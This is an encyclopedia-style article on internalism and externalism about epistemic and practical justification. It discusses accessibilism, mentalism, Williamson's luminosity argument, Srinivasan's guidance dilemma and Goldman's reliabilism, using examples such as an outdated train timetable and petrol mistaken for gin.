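# Internalism and Externalism about Justification in Ethics and Epistemology

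## The question and the terms in which it is asked

Internalism and externalism about justification are two answers to the question of which facts can make a belief or an action justified. Internalists hold that only facts within the person's own perspective count, so two people who are alike internally are justified in believing and doing the same things. Externalists hold that facts outside the person's mind or perspective, including facts the person is unaware of, can also make a difference. The dispute about belief belongs to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and took its present shape around 1980. Ethics has a parallel dispute about whether someone who acts sensibly on a false belief is justified or merely excused. However, moral philosophers mostly use "internalism" and "externalism" for other things, which causes considerable confusion.

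### Two cases

A traveller reads on a station timetable that a train leaves at 9.15, and so believes that it does. In one version of the story, the timetable is current and the train leaves at 9.15. In the other, the railway has moved the departure to 9.05 but nobody has taken the old timetable down. Nothing on or around the timetable shows whether it is current, and the traveller sees, remembers and infers the same things in both versions.

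The other case is about an action and comes from the English moral philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Williams imagines someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. Suppose this person mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, and has a heavy cold that hides the smell, so that the drinker has no more chance of spotting the mistake than the traveller has. Williams describes only the petrol version, but we can add a second drinker with the same wants and beliefs whose glass does hold gin.

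### Being justified and being right

To call a belief justified is to approve of it as an attempt to reach the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes a prominent account on which a belief is justified for a person only if he or she has a good reason for holding it. On this account, someone who guesses 9.15 at random and happens to be right has a true belief but no justification for it.

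On the usual view, a person can also be justified in believing something false. Philosophers call this position fallibilism. The Rebus Community's *Epistemic Justification*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives the example of Jane, who has the experience of seeing a tree and believes that there is a tree. A realistic hallucination could have given her the same experience, so whatever justifies her belief does not guarantee that it is true.

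Success stands to action roughly as truth stands to belief. The traveller who trusts the old timetable reaches the platform at ten past nine and finds the train gone. The plan failed, though it may have been perfectly sensible, and somebody who wandered in at nine for no reason could have caught the train. An action is justified if there are good enough reasons for it. Philosophers call such reasons normative, to distinguish them from a person's motivating reason, which is the consideration in the light of which he or she in fact acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Justification, Motivation, Explanation* defines normative reasons roughly as those that favour or justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer. Such an observer knows what is in the glass. A definition that gave the observer only the drinker's information would have favoured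 the other side, so the choice of definition can settle part of the dispute in advance.

A person can also have a justification but believe or act for some other reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* gives the example of Mike Ditka, the American football coach, who may have excellent reasons to believe that the Chicago Bears will win the Super Bowl, such as their superior defence, but believe it out of wishful thinking. In the article's terms, Ditka has propositional justification (there is justification for him to believe it) but lacks doxastic justification (he does not hold the belief in a justified way). The same distinction applies to actions. A nephew can have every reason to visit a sick aunt but go only because he hopes to inherit from her.

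In *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, Silva and Oliveira describe a common picture of doxastic justification, on which a person justifiably believes something when they have sufficient reasons to believe it, do believe it, and believe it because of those reasons in some suitable sense. Epistemologists call this last link the basing relation. They disagree about whether it depends on what causes the belief, what the believer thinks supports it, or both. These three conditions may not be enough. Silva and Oliveira discuss John Turri's example of two jurors who know the same four damning facts about a defendant and infer from them that he is guilty. One juror, however, thinks the facts are damning because of a reading of tea leaves. Both jurors base their belief on good reasons, but only the other juror's belief seems justified.

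Roderick Firth introduced the distinction between propositional and doxastic justification in 1978. According to De Toffoli's *Intersubjective Propositional Justification*, he was asking whether epistemic concepts could be reduced to ethical ones, and he concluded that they could not. The distinction is useful to internalists because, if basing a belief on a reason is even partly causal, doxastic justification depends on what caused the belief, and people often cannot tell what caused their beliefs. Internalists therefore do better to limit their claim to propositional justification, and most of the debate is about that version of the claim.

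### Internalism as a claim about duplicates

Philosophers usually state the claim precisely in terms of supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. For example, the average mark of a class supervenes on the marks of its pupils, because the average can't change unless at least one pupil's mark does. Internalism about justification is the thesis that justification supervenes on internal facts. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) hold that any two possible individuals who are exactly alike mentally are justified in the same beliefs to the same extent. Other internalists take the internal facts to be those a person can find out by reflection.

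Feldman and Conee support the thesis with examples. In one, Bob and Ray are sitting in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both believe that today is very warm because yesterday's newspaper forecast it. Then Bob goes outside and feels the heat. His belief is now better justified than Ray's, and the obvious explanation is that the temperature has affected Bob's mind and not Ray's. After four more examples, they generalise that whatever creates or improves a justification either brings an outside fact into the mind or makes a purely internal difference. They concede that they have no proof that this pattern always holds.

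Two people who match internally but differ in justification would be an exception. Since the thesis covers all possible individuals, one merely possible pair would refute it. John Gibbons attacked internalism in 2006 with thought experiments of this form, but Moon argues in *Gibbons on Epistemic Internalism* that they do not support the conclusion.

The two travellers may be an example. An internalist has to treat them alike, and will presumably say that both are justified in believing that the train leaves at 9.15. An externalist can say that only the first is justified, because only the first relies on a good guide to the trains. The case of the two drinkers presents the same choice about whether an action is justified.

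Externalists need not accept that verdict on the travellers. They deny a general thesis, so they need only one pair of people who are mentally alike but differ in justification. An externalist who thinks that posted timetables are reliable enough on the whole might count both travellers as justified and look for a counterexample elsewhere. Externalists can also accept that a person's perspective matters. A theory that requires both a good reason in the mind and suitable conditions outside it is still externalist, because the outside conditions can change while the mind stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* classifies William Alston's theory as externalist in this way, although Alston preferred to call it "an internalist externalism".

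### Knowledge, and where the words came from

We should not expect knowledge to supervene on internal facts. The traveller with the current timetable presumably knows when the train leaves, and the other traveller does not, since no one can know what is false. So internalism about knowledge has to be the weaker claim that knowing something requires, among other things, some purely internal condition, such as having good reasons available to reflection.

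The two disputes grew out of an earlier one about what knowledge is. For much of the twentieth century the dominant view was that knowledge is justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. In a well-known case of this kind, Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford, because his colleague Jones drives one to work and talks about the joys of owning it. Jones is only pretending to own it, but another colleague, Brown, does own a Ford. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet few would call it knowledge. The timetable example becomes a similar case if the railway changes most of its times but not the 9.15, because the traveller who reads the old sheet is then right by luck.

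One response was to look for a connection between the belief and the fact. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that a person knows that it is raining when the rain itself causes the belief. Hilary Kornblith, in a short history quoted on the Information Philosopher's *Hilary Kornblith* page, traces the term "externalism" in this sense to David Armstrong's *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), where it covers theories on which a true belief amounts to knowledge because of some natural relation between the believer's state and the situation that makes the belief true. Armstrong thought such theories did without justification, at least in the traditional sense of being able to produce an argument for what one believes. Goldman extended externalism from knowledge to justification in 1979, when he suggested keeping justification and explaining it as the property a belief has when a reliable process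 produces it.

Laurence BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) made the opposition explicit. BonJour started from the regress problem: if each belief needs support from another justified belief, the chain of support may never end. Foundationalists end it with beliefs whose justification does not depend on other beliefs. BonJour treated externalism as a version of foundationalism in which an external relation to the facts justifies these beliefs. He objected that the believer may be unaware of that relation. In his best-known example, Norman is a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having such a power, and who comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expected readers to agree that Norman's belief is not justified.

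The example of Norman combines several questions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates: whether knowledge requires any purely internal condition, whether it requires justification, and whether justification is itself purely internal. Someone who thinks that knowledge doesn't require justification can consistently be an externalist about knowledge and an internalist about justification, so an argument about what Norman knows does not by itself settle what he is justified in believing.

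### Meta-ethics and meta-epistemology

Besides asking what justification depends on, one can ask what kind of thing a judgement about justification is, and whether any facts make it true. For moral judgements, this inquiry is called meta-ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* defines it as the attempt to understand the presuppositions and commitments of moral thought, talk and practice. Its questions include whether there are moral facts and how anyone could learn about them. Meta-epistemology is the corresponding inquiry into judgements about knowledge and justification. Realists in either field hold that there are such facts and that they do not depend on anybody's opinion or on local custom, while anti-realists deny at least one of these claims. The debate between internalists and externalists seems to presuppose a modest realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's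 *Metaepistemology* (2022) notes that it is hard to make sense of the decades-long dispute between Feldman and Goldman unless there is something for one side to be right about.

### Two other things called internalism

One form of internalism in meta-ethics is about moral judgement. Bromwich (2013) states it as the thesis that, necessarily, a person who sincerely judges that he or she morally ought to do something will be motivated to do it. The amoralist is a challenge to this thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the amoralist as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements and remains utterly indifferent to them. Externalists in this debate think that such a person is possible, because moral judgements motivate only contingently, with the help of something else such as a desire to do right. "Internal" here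 describes the connection between the judgement and the motive, not whether the judgement is justified. A fanatic may be powerfully moved by a moral conviction that has no justification. One can therefore accept or reject this thesis and take either side about justification.

The other thesis concerns reasons for action, and Williams is its best-known defender. On the internal interpretation, a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some element of what Williams calls the person's subjective motivational set. The set includes desires, loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction, and deliberation can add to it or remove from it. Williams borrows an example from Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that there is a reason for Owen to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and sound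 deliberation from his own motives would not lead him to join. If the family's claim is true, it states an external reason, one that holds whatever Owen's motives may be. Williams finds it very plausible that all such claims are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons, *Reasons for Action* (2008), separates the two ethical theses using Stephen Darwall's labels. Williams's thesis is an "existence" internalism, about what it takes for there to be a reason, while the thesis about moral judgement is a "judgement" internalism, about what it takes to think that there is one.

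"Internal" in Williams's sense means dependent on the person's motives, not dependent only on what is in the person's mind. The petrol case shows the difference. Williams considers saying that the drinker has a reason to drink, because the drinking is explained in the same way whether the belief behind it is true or false. He decides against this. On his account, a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire rests on a false belief or if the person is wrong that the action will serve it. So the drinker has no reason to drink the petrol, and only thinks there is one. Williams also allows that people can have reasons they are unaware of, because they don't know some relevant fact.

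The drinker with petrol and the drinker with real gin want the same thing and believe the same things, but on Williams's account only the one with gin has a reason to drink. Williams's "internal" reasons therefore do not supervene on what is internal to the agent. If the justification of an action depended on such reasons, a theory generally called internalist would lead to externalism about justification. An internalist about justification would instead have to appeal to Williams's claim that the petrol drinker acts rationally relative to his false belief, and argue that being justified is just being rational in this sense.

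## What makes a fact internal to a thinker

Internalists agree that people who are alike internally are alike in justification, but disagree about what counts as internal. A very narrow answer leaves many ordinary beliefs without justification, while a very broad one may include facts that internalists want to exclude.

### From beliefs to the whole mind

On the narrowest accounts, which John Pollock's textbook chapter *Externalism* calls "doxastic" theories, whether a belief is justified depends exclusively on what else the person believes. The belief of the traveller at the station that there is a 9.15 train would then be justified by another belief, that the timetable lists one. How the timetable looks would matter only because it caused that second belief.

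The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy formulates internalism as the view that only facts the agent believes are relevant. This looks doxastic too, but taken literally it excludes anything the agent falsely believes. Both drinkers believe that there is gin in the glass, but only the one with real gin believes a fact. The two could therefore differ in justification although they match internally. To make the formulation internalist in the sense used here, we have to count whatever the agent believes, true or false.

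Both sides have extreme versions with implications that few people would accept. If only the agent's beliefs matter, someone who takes petrol for gin out of wishful thinking is as justified in drinking it as anyone else who believes it is gin. If the agent's beliefs make no difference, someone who wants gin is justified in drinking a glass of it even while convinced that it is petrol.

One way to avoid the first is to hold that only what a person knows or justifiably believes can justify anything. Alston (1988), in *An Internalist Externalism*, describes this view as a "perspectival" internalism. He rejects it, partly because it does not allow experience to justify a belief directly. When someone has a headache, the headache itself seems to justify her belief that she has one, rather than some other justified belief about it.

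Consciousness internalism, another view that Alston describes and rejects, includes the headache. It holds that only states of affairs of which the person is actually aware can justify. Alston thinks this leads to a regress. The view also has a more everyday problem, which Alvin Goldman raised against internalists in general. At any given moment we are thinking about almost nothing of what we know, so if only present awareness counts, it is unclear what justifies the rest.

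Feldman and Conee offer two answers. An internalist can say that, in the most basic sense, only conscious evidence justifies, and that beliefs stored in memory are justified in a derivative sense if the person has also stored reasons for them. Or the internalist can count stored memories as evidence. Goldman had objected to an earlier version of the derivative sense with the example of a train passenger who has just woken up and not yet opened his eyes. The passenger is disposed to have experiences of the landscape, since he would have them if he looked, but he is not yet justified in believing anything about its details. Feldman and Conee reply that the passenger is only able to acquire evidence, while someone who remembers yesterday's landscape already has some.

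On a more popular account, accessibilism, a fact is internal to a person if they *can* become aware of it by reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some accessibilists require access only to the reasons or evidence that support a belief, while others hold that we also have access to whether this support is adequate.

They also disagree about how easy the access must be. Carl Ginet requires that a person be able to know every fact their justification needs just by reflecting clearly on whether it obtains. Alston objects that people often recognise an acquaintance from subtle visual cues that they could not specify however hard they thought. Many political opinions likewise rest on a mass of evidence that their holders could not list. Alston therefore requires only that whatever justifies a belief be the *sort* of thing people can usually notice by reflecting, even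 if this person can't do so on this occasion. This requirement still excludes brain states that nobody knows anything about.

Mentalism drops the requirement of access. On this view, which Feldman and Conee prefer, the internal facts are the facts about the person's mental states, including dispositional ones such as stored beliefs. In one of their examples, a novice and an expert birdwatcher get exactly the same view of a woodpecker. The expert knows what woodpeckers look like, and this mental difference is why only the expert is justified in believing that the bird is a woodpecker.

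### Where the accounts come apart

Accessibilism and mentalism agree about most examples, because people can usually find out by reflection what they believe, feel and remember. They disagree if some mental states can't be discovered this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry retells a case from Amia Srinivasan. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's home. The friend's father is polite and generous, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She can't identify anything he did that would support this. In fact he is racist, and Nour has subconsciously picked up subtle cues in his behaviour.

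Srinivasan thinks that Nour's belief that her host is racist is justified and counts as knowledge. An accessibilist of Ginet's kind must either disagree or find the justification in something Nour can reflect on, such as the strength of her conviction. But another guest could feel the same conviction out of mere dislike. A mentalist can treat the two guests differently, since only Nour has registered the cues. John Turri's *General Argument Against Internalism* defines mentalism as the view that mental features to which a person lacks unproblematic access can at least possibly help to determine the standing of a belief. But Nour's justification is then hidden from her, which is what many internalists dislike about externalism.

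Forgotten sources are another difficulty. Feldman and Conee discuss Goldman's example of Sally, who once read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy. She still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it. In a variant, she read it in the *National Inquirer*, which Goldman takes to be unreliable, and has forgotten that too. Her present mental states can be the same in both versions, so Feldman and Conee have to treat her belief as equally justified in both. They accept this, and say that Sally in the variant has a justified true belief that isn't knowledge. They admit it may seem odd that forgetting a bad source can make a belief justified. They explain that Sally has lost a defeater, something that took away the justification her belief would otherwise have had. They add that if she had learned about broccoli from the *Inquirer* and about peas from the *Times*, and had forgotten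 both sources, it would be unreasonable for her to give up one belief and keep the other. That seems right about what Sally should do now, although an externalist can reply that the belief about broccoli was never justified.

Mentalists also have to decide which states are mental. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that knowing is a mental state in its own right. Others hold that seeing a tree is a different kind of mental state from hallucinating one, even if the person can't tell them apart. If knowing is a mental state, the traveller who reads the current timetable and the traveller who reads the old one differ mentally, because only one of them knows when the train leaves. Mentalism would then allow an externalist verdict about them, a result that few people who call themselves internalists want, as the Stanford entry notes.

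The obvious repair is to leave out states such as knowing and seeing, which require the world to be a certain way, and to count only states such as believing and seeming to see. But the mentalist needs a reason for the restriction. One good reason is that the traveller with the old timetable can't tell by reflection that he doesn't know, but a mentalist who gives this reason is relying on accessibilism.

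A thinker may also have access to facts outside the mind. In *Access Externalism*, Gibbons (2006) describes making a cream cheese omelette. He checked the ingredients the night before, so he believes that he will soon have one. He hasn't noticed a note in plain sight on the refrigerator door, where his household leaves such notes, saying that the cream cheese has run out. In a second version, there is cream cheese and no note, but everything in his mind is the same. Gibbons thinks that his belief is justified only in the second version. He argues that in the first, he ought to know that there is no cream cheese. People shouldn't believe what they ought to know is false, and a belief that someone shouldn't hold isn't justified. He invites readers who disagree to imagine larger and larger notes, up to a brightly lit billboard.

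Gibbons thinks an outside fact matters only if the person is in a position to know it, roughly without a significant change in his or her situation. If the note were in somebody else's pocket, the man would be justified. Gibbons therefore keeps the access requirement but gives up internalism, because a note on the refrigerator is as accessible in this everyday sense as most of what is in our minds. An internalist can answer that the man looked carelessly but still believed what his evidence supported. Someone who finds that answer natural will want to define access as access by reflection alone, and must then explain why a moment's reflection should matter so much more than a glance at the refrigerator.

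In *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism*, Gertler (2015) doubts that access should define what is internal to a thinker. The paper concerns a dispute in the philosophy of mind about whether what people think depends partly on their surroundings. Internalism in that dispute, like mentalism, is a claim about what lies within the thinker, yet many of the arguments on both sides are about access. Gertler argues that the central question is whether external factors matter to the rational relations between a person's thoughts, and sides with the internalists. The dispute also affects mentalism about justification, because if surroundings help determine what people think, two people with identical bodies can differ mentally, and not all facts about the mind are facts about what is inside the person.

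### Why guidance seems to favour internalism

Many internalists say reflection matters because rules about what to believe or do have to be able to guide us. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, collects statements of this idea from both epistemology and ethics. Frank Jackson, for example, objects to the theory that we should always do what will in fact have the best results, because we often can't tell what that is. He says a guide to action has to be "a story from the inside of an agent".

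Philosophers call such rules norms. A norm requires or permits a person to do or believe something if a certain condition holds. An external norm for the traveller might be "if the timetable is current, believe what it lists". The traveller can't tell whether this condition holds. An internal norm might be "if you seem to see a time on the timetable and have no reason to doubt it, believe it". Both travellers seem able to follow this norm.

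The argument for accessibilism needs three premises: (1) genuine norms must always be able to guide us; (2) a norm can guide us only when we are in a position to know whether its condition holds; and (3) the only conditions we are always in a position to know about are those of our own minds. If all three are true, only internal norms are genuine, and justification depends on internal facts. A related argument starts from blame instead of guidance.

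### Williamson's argument about feeling cold

Williamson attacked the third premise in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He calls a condition "luminous" if, whenever people are in it, they are in a position to know that they are. He argues that even feeling cold, which seems to be an excellent candidate, is not luminous. *Disjunctive Luminosity* (Johnson 2021) summarises his example. You feel freezing at dawn and hot by noon. You attend to how cold you feel all morning, but you warm up so slowly that you notice no difference from one millisecond to the next.

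Let t₀, t₁, …, tₙ be moments one millisecond apart, where t₀ is dawn and tₙ is noon. The argument runs:

1. If you feel cold at tᵢ, you are in a position to know at tᵢ that you feel cold. (This is the assumption that feeling cold is luminous.)
2. If you are in a position to know at tᵢ that you feel cold, you feel cold at tᵢ₊₁.
3. So if you feel cold at tᵢ, you feel cold at tᵢ₊₁.
4. You feel cold at t₀.

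You feel cold at t₀, so by step 3 you feel cold at t₁. Repeating this step, we conclude that you feel cold at noon. But at noon you feel hot, so at least one of the steps must be false, and Williamson rejects step 1.

The argument depends on step 2, which Williamson defends by arguing that knowledge has to be safe from error. A belief that could easily have been false isn't knowledge. Suppose that tᵢ is the last moment at which you feel cold. You can't distinguish it from tᵢ₊₁, so if you believe at tᵢ that you feel cold, you will probably still believe it, with almost the same confidence, a millisecond later, when it is false. Your belief at tᵢ is true, but it is too close to a false belief to be knowledge.

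Srinivasan explains in *Are We Luminous?* that the argument is supposed to generalise, because we can construct a similar slow change for almost any other condition. The exceptions are trivial conditions, such as those that hold in every possible case. The argument does not imply that we never know our own minds. You know at dawn that you are freezing, and the problem arises only near the border between feeling cold and not feeling cold.

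Most critics attack step 2. *Luminous Margins* (Weatherson 2004) argues that Williamson uses the wrong safety principle and that the right one might not conflict with luminosity. Other critics suggest that feeling cold partly consists in believing that you feel cold. If the feeling and the belief stop at the same instant, you have no false belief a millisecond later to undermine your earlier knowledge. Williamson's defenders reply that confidence fades gradually even if belief doesn't, so you would still have misplaced confidence just after you stopped feeling cold. Some critics also suspect that step 2 depends on the kind of reasoning that seems to prove that one grain of sand is a heap. *Are we luminous?* tries to answer this charge.

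Srinivasan has other reasons to doubt that we always know our own minds. Several writers, including Alison Gopnik and Eric Schwitzgebel, argue from psychological experiments that people can be wrong about their own mental states even when they reflect carefully. Srinivasan also says she is sometimes unsure, after careful thought, whether she is angry or merely annoyed. These doubts don't depend on a long series of tiny changes, and they concern states that matter more to us than feeling slightly cold.

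### Srinivasan's dilemma

If Williamson is right, replacing external conditions with mental ones doesn't produce norms that can always guide us. Suppose we replace "do whatever would have the best results" with "do whatever you *believe* would have the best results". People aren't always in a position to know what they believe, so they can't always tell what the new norm requires either. The same goes for "believe only what is probable on your evidence". Internalists object that we can't always tell what external norms require, but Srinivasan concludes that this is true of every norm.

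An internalist might respond by weakening the requirement. Srinivasan points out that we ordinarily count a norm as a guide even if it sometimes fails us. One of her examples is the custom of laying one more place at the Passover table than there will be guests. Hosts don't always know how many places to lay, because a guest may not turn up, but it would be odd to say that nobody can follow the custom. She even imagines a norm that lottery ticket holders should buy a Ferrari today if and only if their ticket will win tomorrow. They can't know whether it will win, but they know that it probably won't, which gives them some guidance.

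This leaves internalists with a dilemma. If a norm can guide us only when we can always tell what it requires, no norm can guide us, internal or external. If guidance requires less, many external norms can guide us too. For instance, we often know that our eyesight is reliable, so a norm that permits only reliably formed beliefs can often guide us.

Internalists could still claim that their norms guide us *more often*. Srinivasan allows this, but says they must then stop treating the occasional failure of an external norm as decisive. The claim also needs defending, because Schwitzgebel thinks we often know the world around us better than our own minds. If he is right, external norms might be the better guides. Srinivasan's argument is aimed at accessibilists, so mentalists who never appealed to access can ignore it, though she asks them why, in that case, only mental states should matter.

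### Bradley's reply

Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, accepts Williamson's conclusion and defends accessibilism anyway. He thinks that the argument against it confuses two claims, which differ in the order of "every" and "some":

- In every situation, there is some internal norm that can guide the person.
- There is some internal norm that can guide the person in every situation.

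Williamson's argument refutes only the claim that a single non-trivial internal norm always guides us. According to Bradley, internalists need only the weaker claim that in every case some norm or other does. Inferring the first claim from the second would be a quantifier shift fallacy, like concluding that one person has climbed every mountain because each mountain has been climbed by someone.

Bradley's example is the toy norm "if you are cold, you ought to dance". Someone on the border of being cold may not be in a position to know that she is cold, so this norm can't guide her. But she may well know that she isn't hot, so she can be guided by a weaker norm, such as "if you are not hot, you may dance". When she is freezing, the original norm can guide her. Bradley expects that whenever someone isn't in a position to know that one condition holds, there is a less specific condition that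 she is in a position to know holds.

This is a fair answer to the argument as he states it, but if the original norm is true, the woman on the border *ought* to dance, while the only guidance she has is that she *may*. She always has some guidance, but it doesn't cover everything she ought to do. An accessibilist should probably say that the original norm isn't quite true, because it makes her obligations depend on something she can't find out.

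Bradley's bolder proposal avoids this problem. He combines all the particular norms into one, the "Uber-norm", which has a clause for each possible body of accessible evidence. Roughly, if the total evidence you know yourself to have is C, you should do this; if it is D, you should do that; and so on. Everyone is always in one of the listed states, so the list as a whole is trivial in Williamson's sense and his argument doesn't apply to it, even though the clauses give different people different instructions.

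Someone might object that people don't always know what their total evidence is, but Bradley replies that they don't have to. Suppose a man is very cold but knows only that he is cold. He falls under the clause for people whose known evidence is that they are cold, not the clause for people who know that they are very cold.

It is harder to explain how he can tell which clause applies. He knows that he is cold, but he may not know that this is *all* he knows. Bradley answers that he can be guided without this further knowledge if he responds to the relevant facts in the right way. Speakers follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state. Huckleberry Finn rightly doesn't turn in an escaped slave, though he believes that he should, and Bradley finds it plausible that Huck is guided by moral rules he knows only implicitly. Bradley responds similarly to the objection that accessibilism requires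 access to one's access, and so on without end. He argues that a fact about what is accessible can matter without being accessible itself.

But externalists can use this answer too. They can write a list with a clause for every possible situation, external facts included, so that everyone is in one of the situations listed. People can't always tell which one they are in, but Bradley has just said that they needn't, provided that they respond to the facts. Someone with good eyesight responds to whether there is a tree ahead. If responsiveness is enough for guidance, the external norm "if there is a tree in plain view, believe that there is" guides her most of the time, which is the second half of Srinivasan's dilemma again.

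Bradley suggests that internal states are special because they are better integrated with the rest of the person, particularly with the systems that control behaviour. He mentions someone who can say only that a pointer is between 52 and 54, but who reaches straight for 53 when asked to grab it. This integration may be a good reason to treat states of mind differently from facts about timetables. But it also applies to states that a person can't find by reflection, so it supports mentalism better than accessibilism. Bradley agrees, and says he defends accessibilism because it is harder to defend.

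His reply preserves one advantage for internalists. A person whose brain has recently been put in a vat, and who receives the experiences of a normal life, can't respond to what is around her, because nothing she experiences depends on it in the normal way. Norms about trees and timetables are useless to her, but she can still respond to how things seem, and some internal norm can guide her. How much this advantage matters depends on whether a theory of justification must guide people who are cut off from the world, or only people who are sometimes wrong about it.

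## Whether justified beliefs must be likely to be true

Externalists can grant that only internal norms could guide a brain in a vat and still ask what that guidance is for. People form beliefs to get things right, and if following a norm made nobody more likely to do so, it is hard to see why anyone should care about following it. Many externalists conclude that a justified belief must be likely to be true, which usually depends on facts outside the believer's mind.

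### The argument from truth

Some internalists share the starting point. BonJour, who invented Norman the clairvoyant as an objection to externalism, wrote in 1985 that justification would be of dubious worth if justified beliefs weren't substantially more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two arguments for externalism in remarks like this. One is about the value of justification:

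1. Justification always makes a belief better from the point of view of someone who wants the truth.
2. It does so by making the belief more likely to be true.
3. Whether something makes a belief more likely to be true depends partly on external facts.
4. So justification depends partly on external facts.

Premise 2 is open to doubt. Suppose that two people both believe something true, one through a reliable method and the other through a lucky guess. If truth is all we want, the reliability of the first person's method seems to add nothing, since both already have a true belief. And if justification is valuable only as a means to truth, it's unclear what it is worth to the traveller with the old timetable, whose belief is false.

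The other argument is that justification is what distinguishes knowledge from a lucky guess, and only a real connection with the truth could remove the luck. But Smith, who believes on good evidence that someone in his office owns a Ford, is justified and still right only by luck. Most epistemologists therefore think that knowledge has a further requirement beyond justified true belief. They can place the external conditions in this requirement, often called "warrant", and leave justification internal.

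Internalists can also take "likely to be true" to mean likely *given the person's evidence*, rather than that beliefs formed in that way are mostly true. Given what the two travellers have read, the train is likely to leave at 9.15, even if the railway has since changed the timetable. This reading keeps only a weak link between justification and truth, because in an unlucky enough world people could follow their evidence all their lives and nearly always be wrong.

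### Goldman's reliabilism

The standard way to build in the stronger link comes from Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), which takes normative ethics as its model. A utilitarian can explain rightness without using moral words, by saying that an act is right if and only if it produces at least as much net happiness as any alternative. Goldman wanted to explain justified belief in the same way, without terms such as "good grounds" or "knows".

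A belief can be unjustified even if it can't be false. Goldman's example is Humperdink, whose logic teacher, Elmer Fraud, tells him that any "either-or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink has no reason to trust Fraud, but believes one of these statements because of the rule. One of its parts is "I exist", so nobody could believe the statement falsely. Humperdink hasn't noticed this, and his belief is not justified.

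Goldman argues that we have to look at what causes a belief. Perception, memory, introspection and careful reasoning are good causes because they produce mostly true beliefs, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation are bad ones because they produce many errors. He therefore proposes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it. This also fits the fact that justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from thirty yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the far distance, and beliefs formed from close up are more often true. A reliable process needn't be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

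Reasoning and memory need special treatment, because even the best reasoning leads to false conclusions from false premises. Goldman calls a process of this kind *conditionally* reliable if enough of the beliefs it produces are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. The theory then has three clauses:

- A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process that doesn't start from other beliefs, such as perception.
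- A belief is also justified if it results from a conditionally reliable process and the beliefs that the process started from were themselves justified.
- No other beliefs are justified.

Goldman counts only events inside the thinker as part of the process that forms a belief. The two travellers read their timetables and draw their conclusions in the same way, so if people who do this are mostly right, both are justified, and the one with the old timetable is merely unlucky. The theory is still externalist, because in a country where most posted timetables were out of date, people who trusted them would not be justified, even if nothing in their minds were different.

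The example also shows a weakness that Goldman acknowledged. Only a general type of process can produce true beliefs most of the time, and the process behind any particular belief belongs to many types. Trusting posted timetables may be reliable even if trusting this company's timetables in the week after a change is not. A type so narrow that it occurs only once is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Goldman thought that we ordinarily use broad types but could not say exactly which, and without a rule for choosing them, his theory does not determine whether a belief is justified in many cases.

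Goldman also saw that reliability isn't quite enough. Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and that his memories of it are inventions. If Jones ignores them, his beliefs still come from a reliable memory, but they no longer seem justified. Goldman therefore added that a belief is justified only if no other reliable process available to the person, such as taking proper account of evidence he already has, would have led him to give it up. So even on a theory built around reliability, what Jones has heard affects whether his beliefs are justified.

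### Rules, and what makes them right

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman restated the theory in two stages. A belief is justified if a right system of rules permits it and nothing undermines the permission. A system of rules is right if the psychological processes it permits produce a high enough proportion of true beliefs. Goldman tentatively suggested that this proportion should be more than half.

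The rules for justified belief might mention only internal states. For example, one might permit people to believe what they seem to see when they have no reason for doubt, which is just the sort of rule an internalist would propose. But the rule is right because people who follow it mostly form true beliefs, and whether they do depends on the world. The believer needn't know that the rule is reliable or be able to find out.

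Rule-consequentialism in ethics has the same structure. It holds that an act is right if it conforms to certain rules, and that these are the right rules because following them promotes something valuable overall, though not in every case. Someone who keeps a promise may therefore act rightly even if keeping it does harm on this occasion. Likewise, the right rules for belief can permit a belief that happens to be false.

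The two-stage theory suggests an argument for externalism that doesn't rely on intuitions about strange cases:

1. A theory of justification should explain why some beliefs count as justified and others don't.
2. Externalist theories such as reliabilism explain this better than internalist ones.
3. So we should prefer an externalist theory.

Internalists and externalists can agree that seeming to see a tree justifies the belief that there is one, and that hoping for a tree doesn't. Reliabilists can explain the difference by saying that seeming to see a tree, unlike hoping for one, is a good guide to whether a tree is there. An internalist who only lists the states that justify beliefs hasn't explained why those states justify them. Reliabilism also easily explains how animals and small children can have justified beliefs without having opinions about where their beliefs come from.

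Internalists reply that they have an explanation too. They hold that responding to how things seem is a rational way of pursuing the truth, and that we can know this without investigating how often it succeeds. Many of them think that the link between experience and justification is necessary, whereas reliabilists must accept that it depends on how experience happens to be connected with the world. The case of the deceived thinker illustrates this disagreement.

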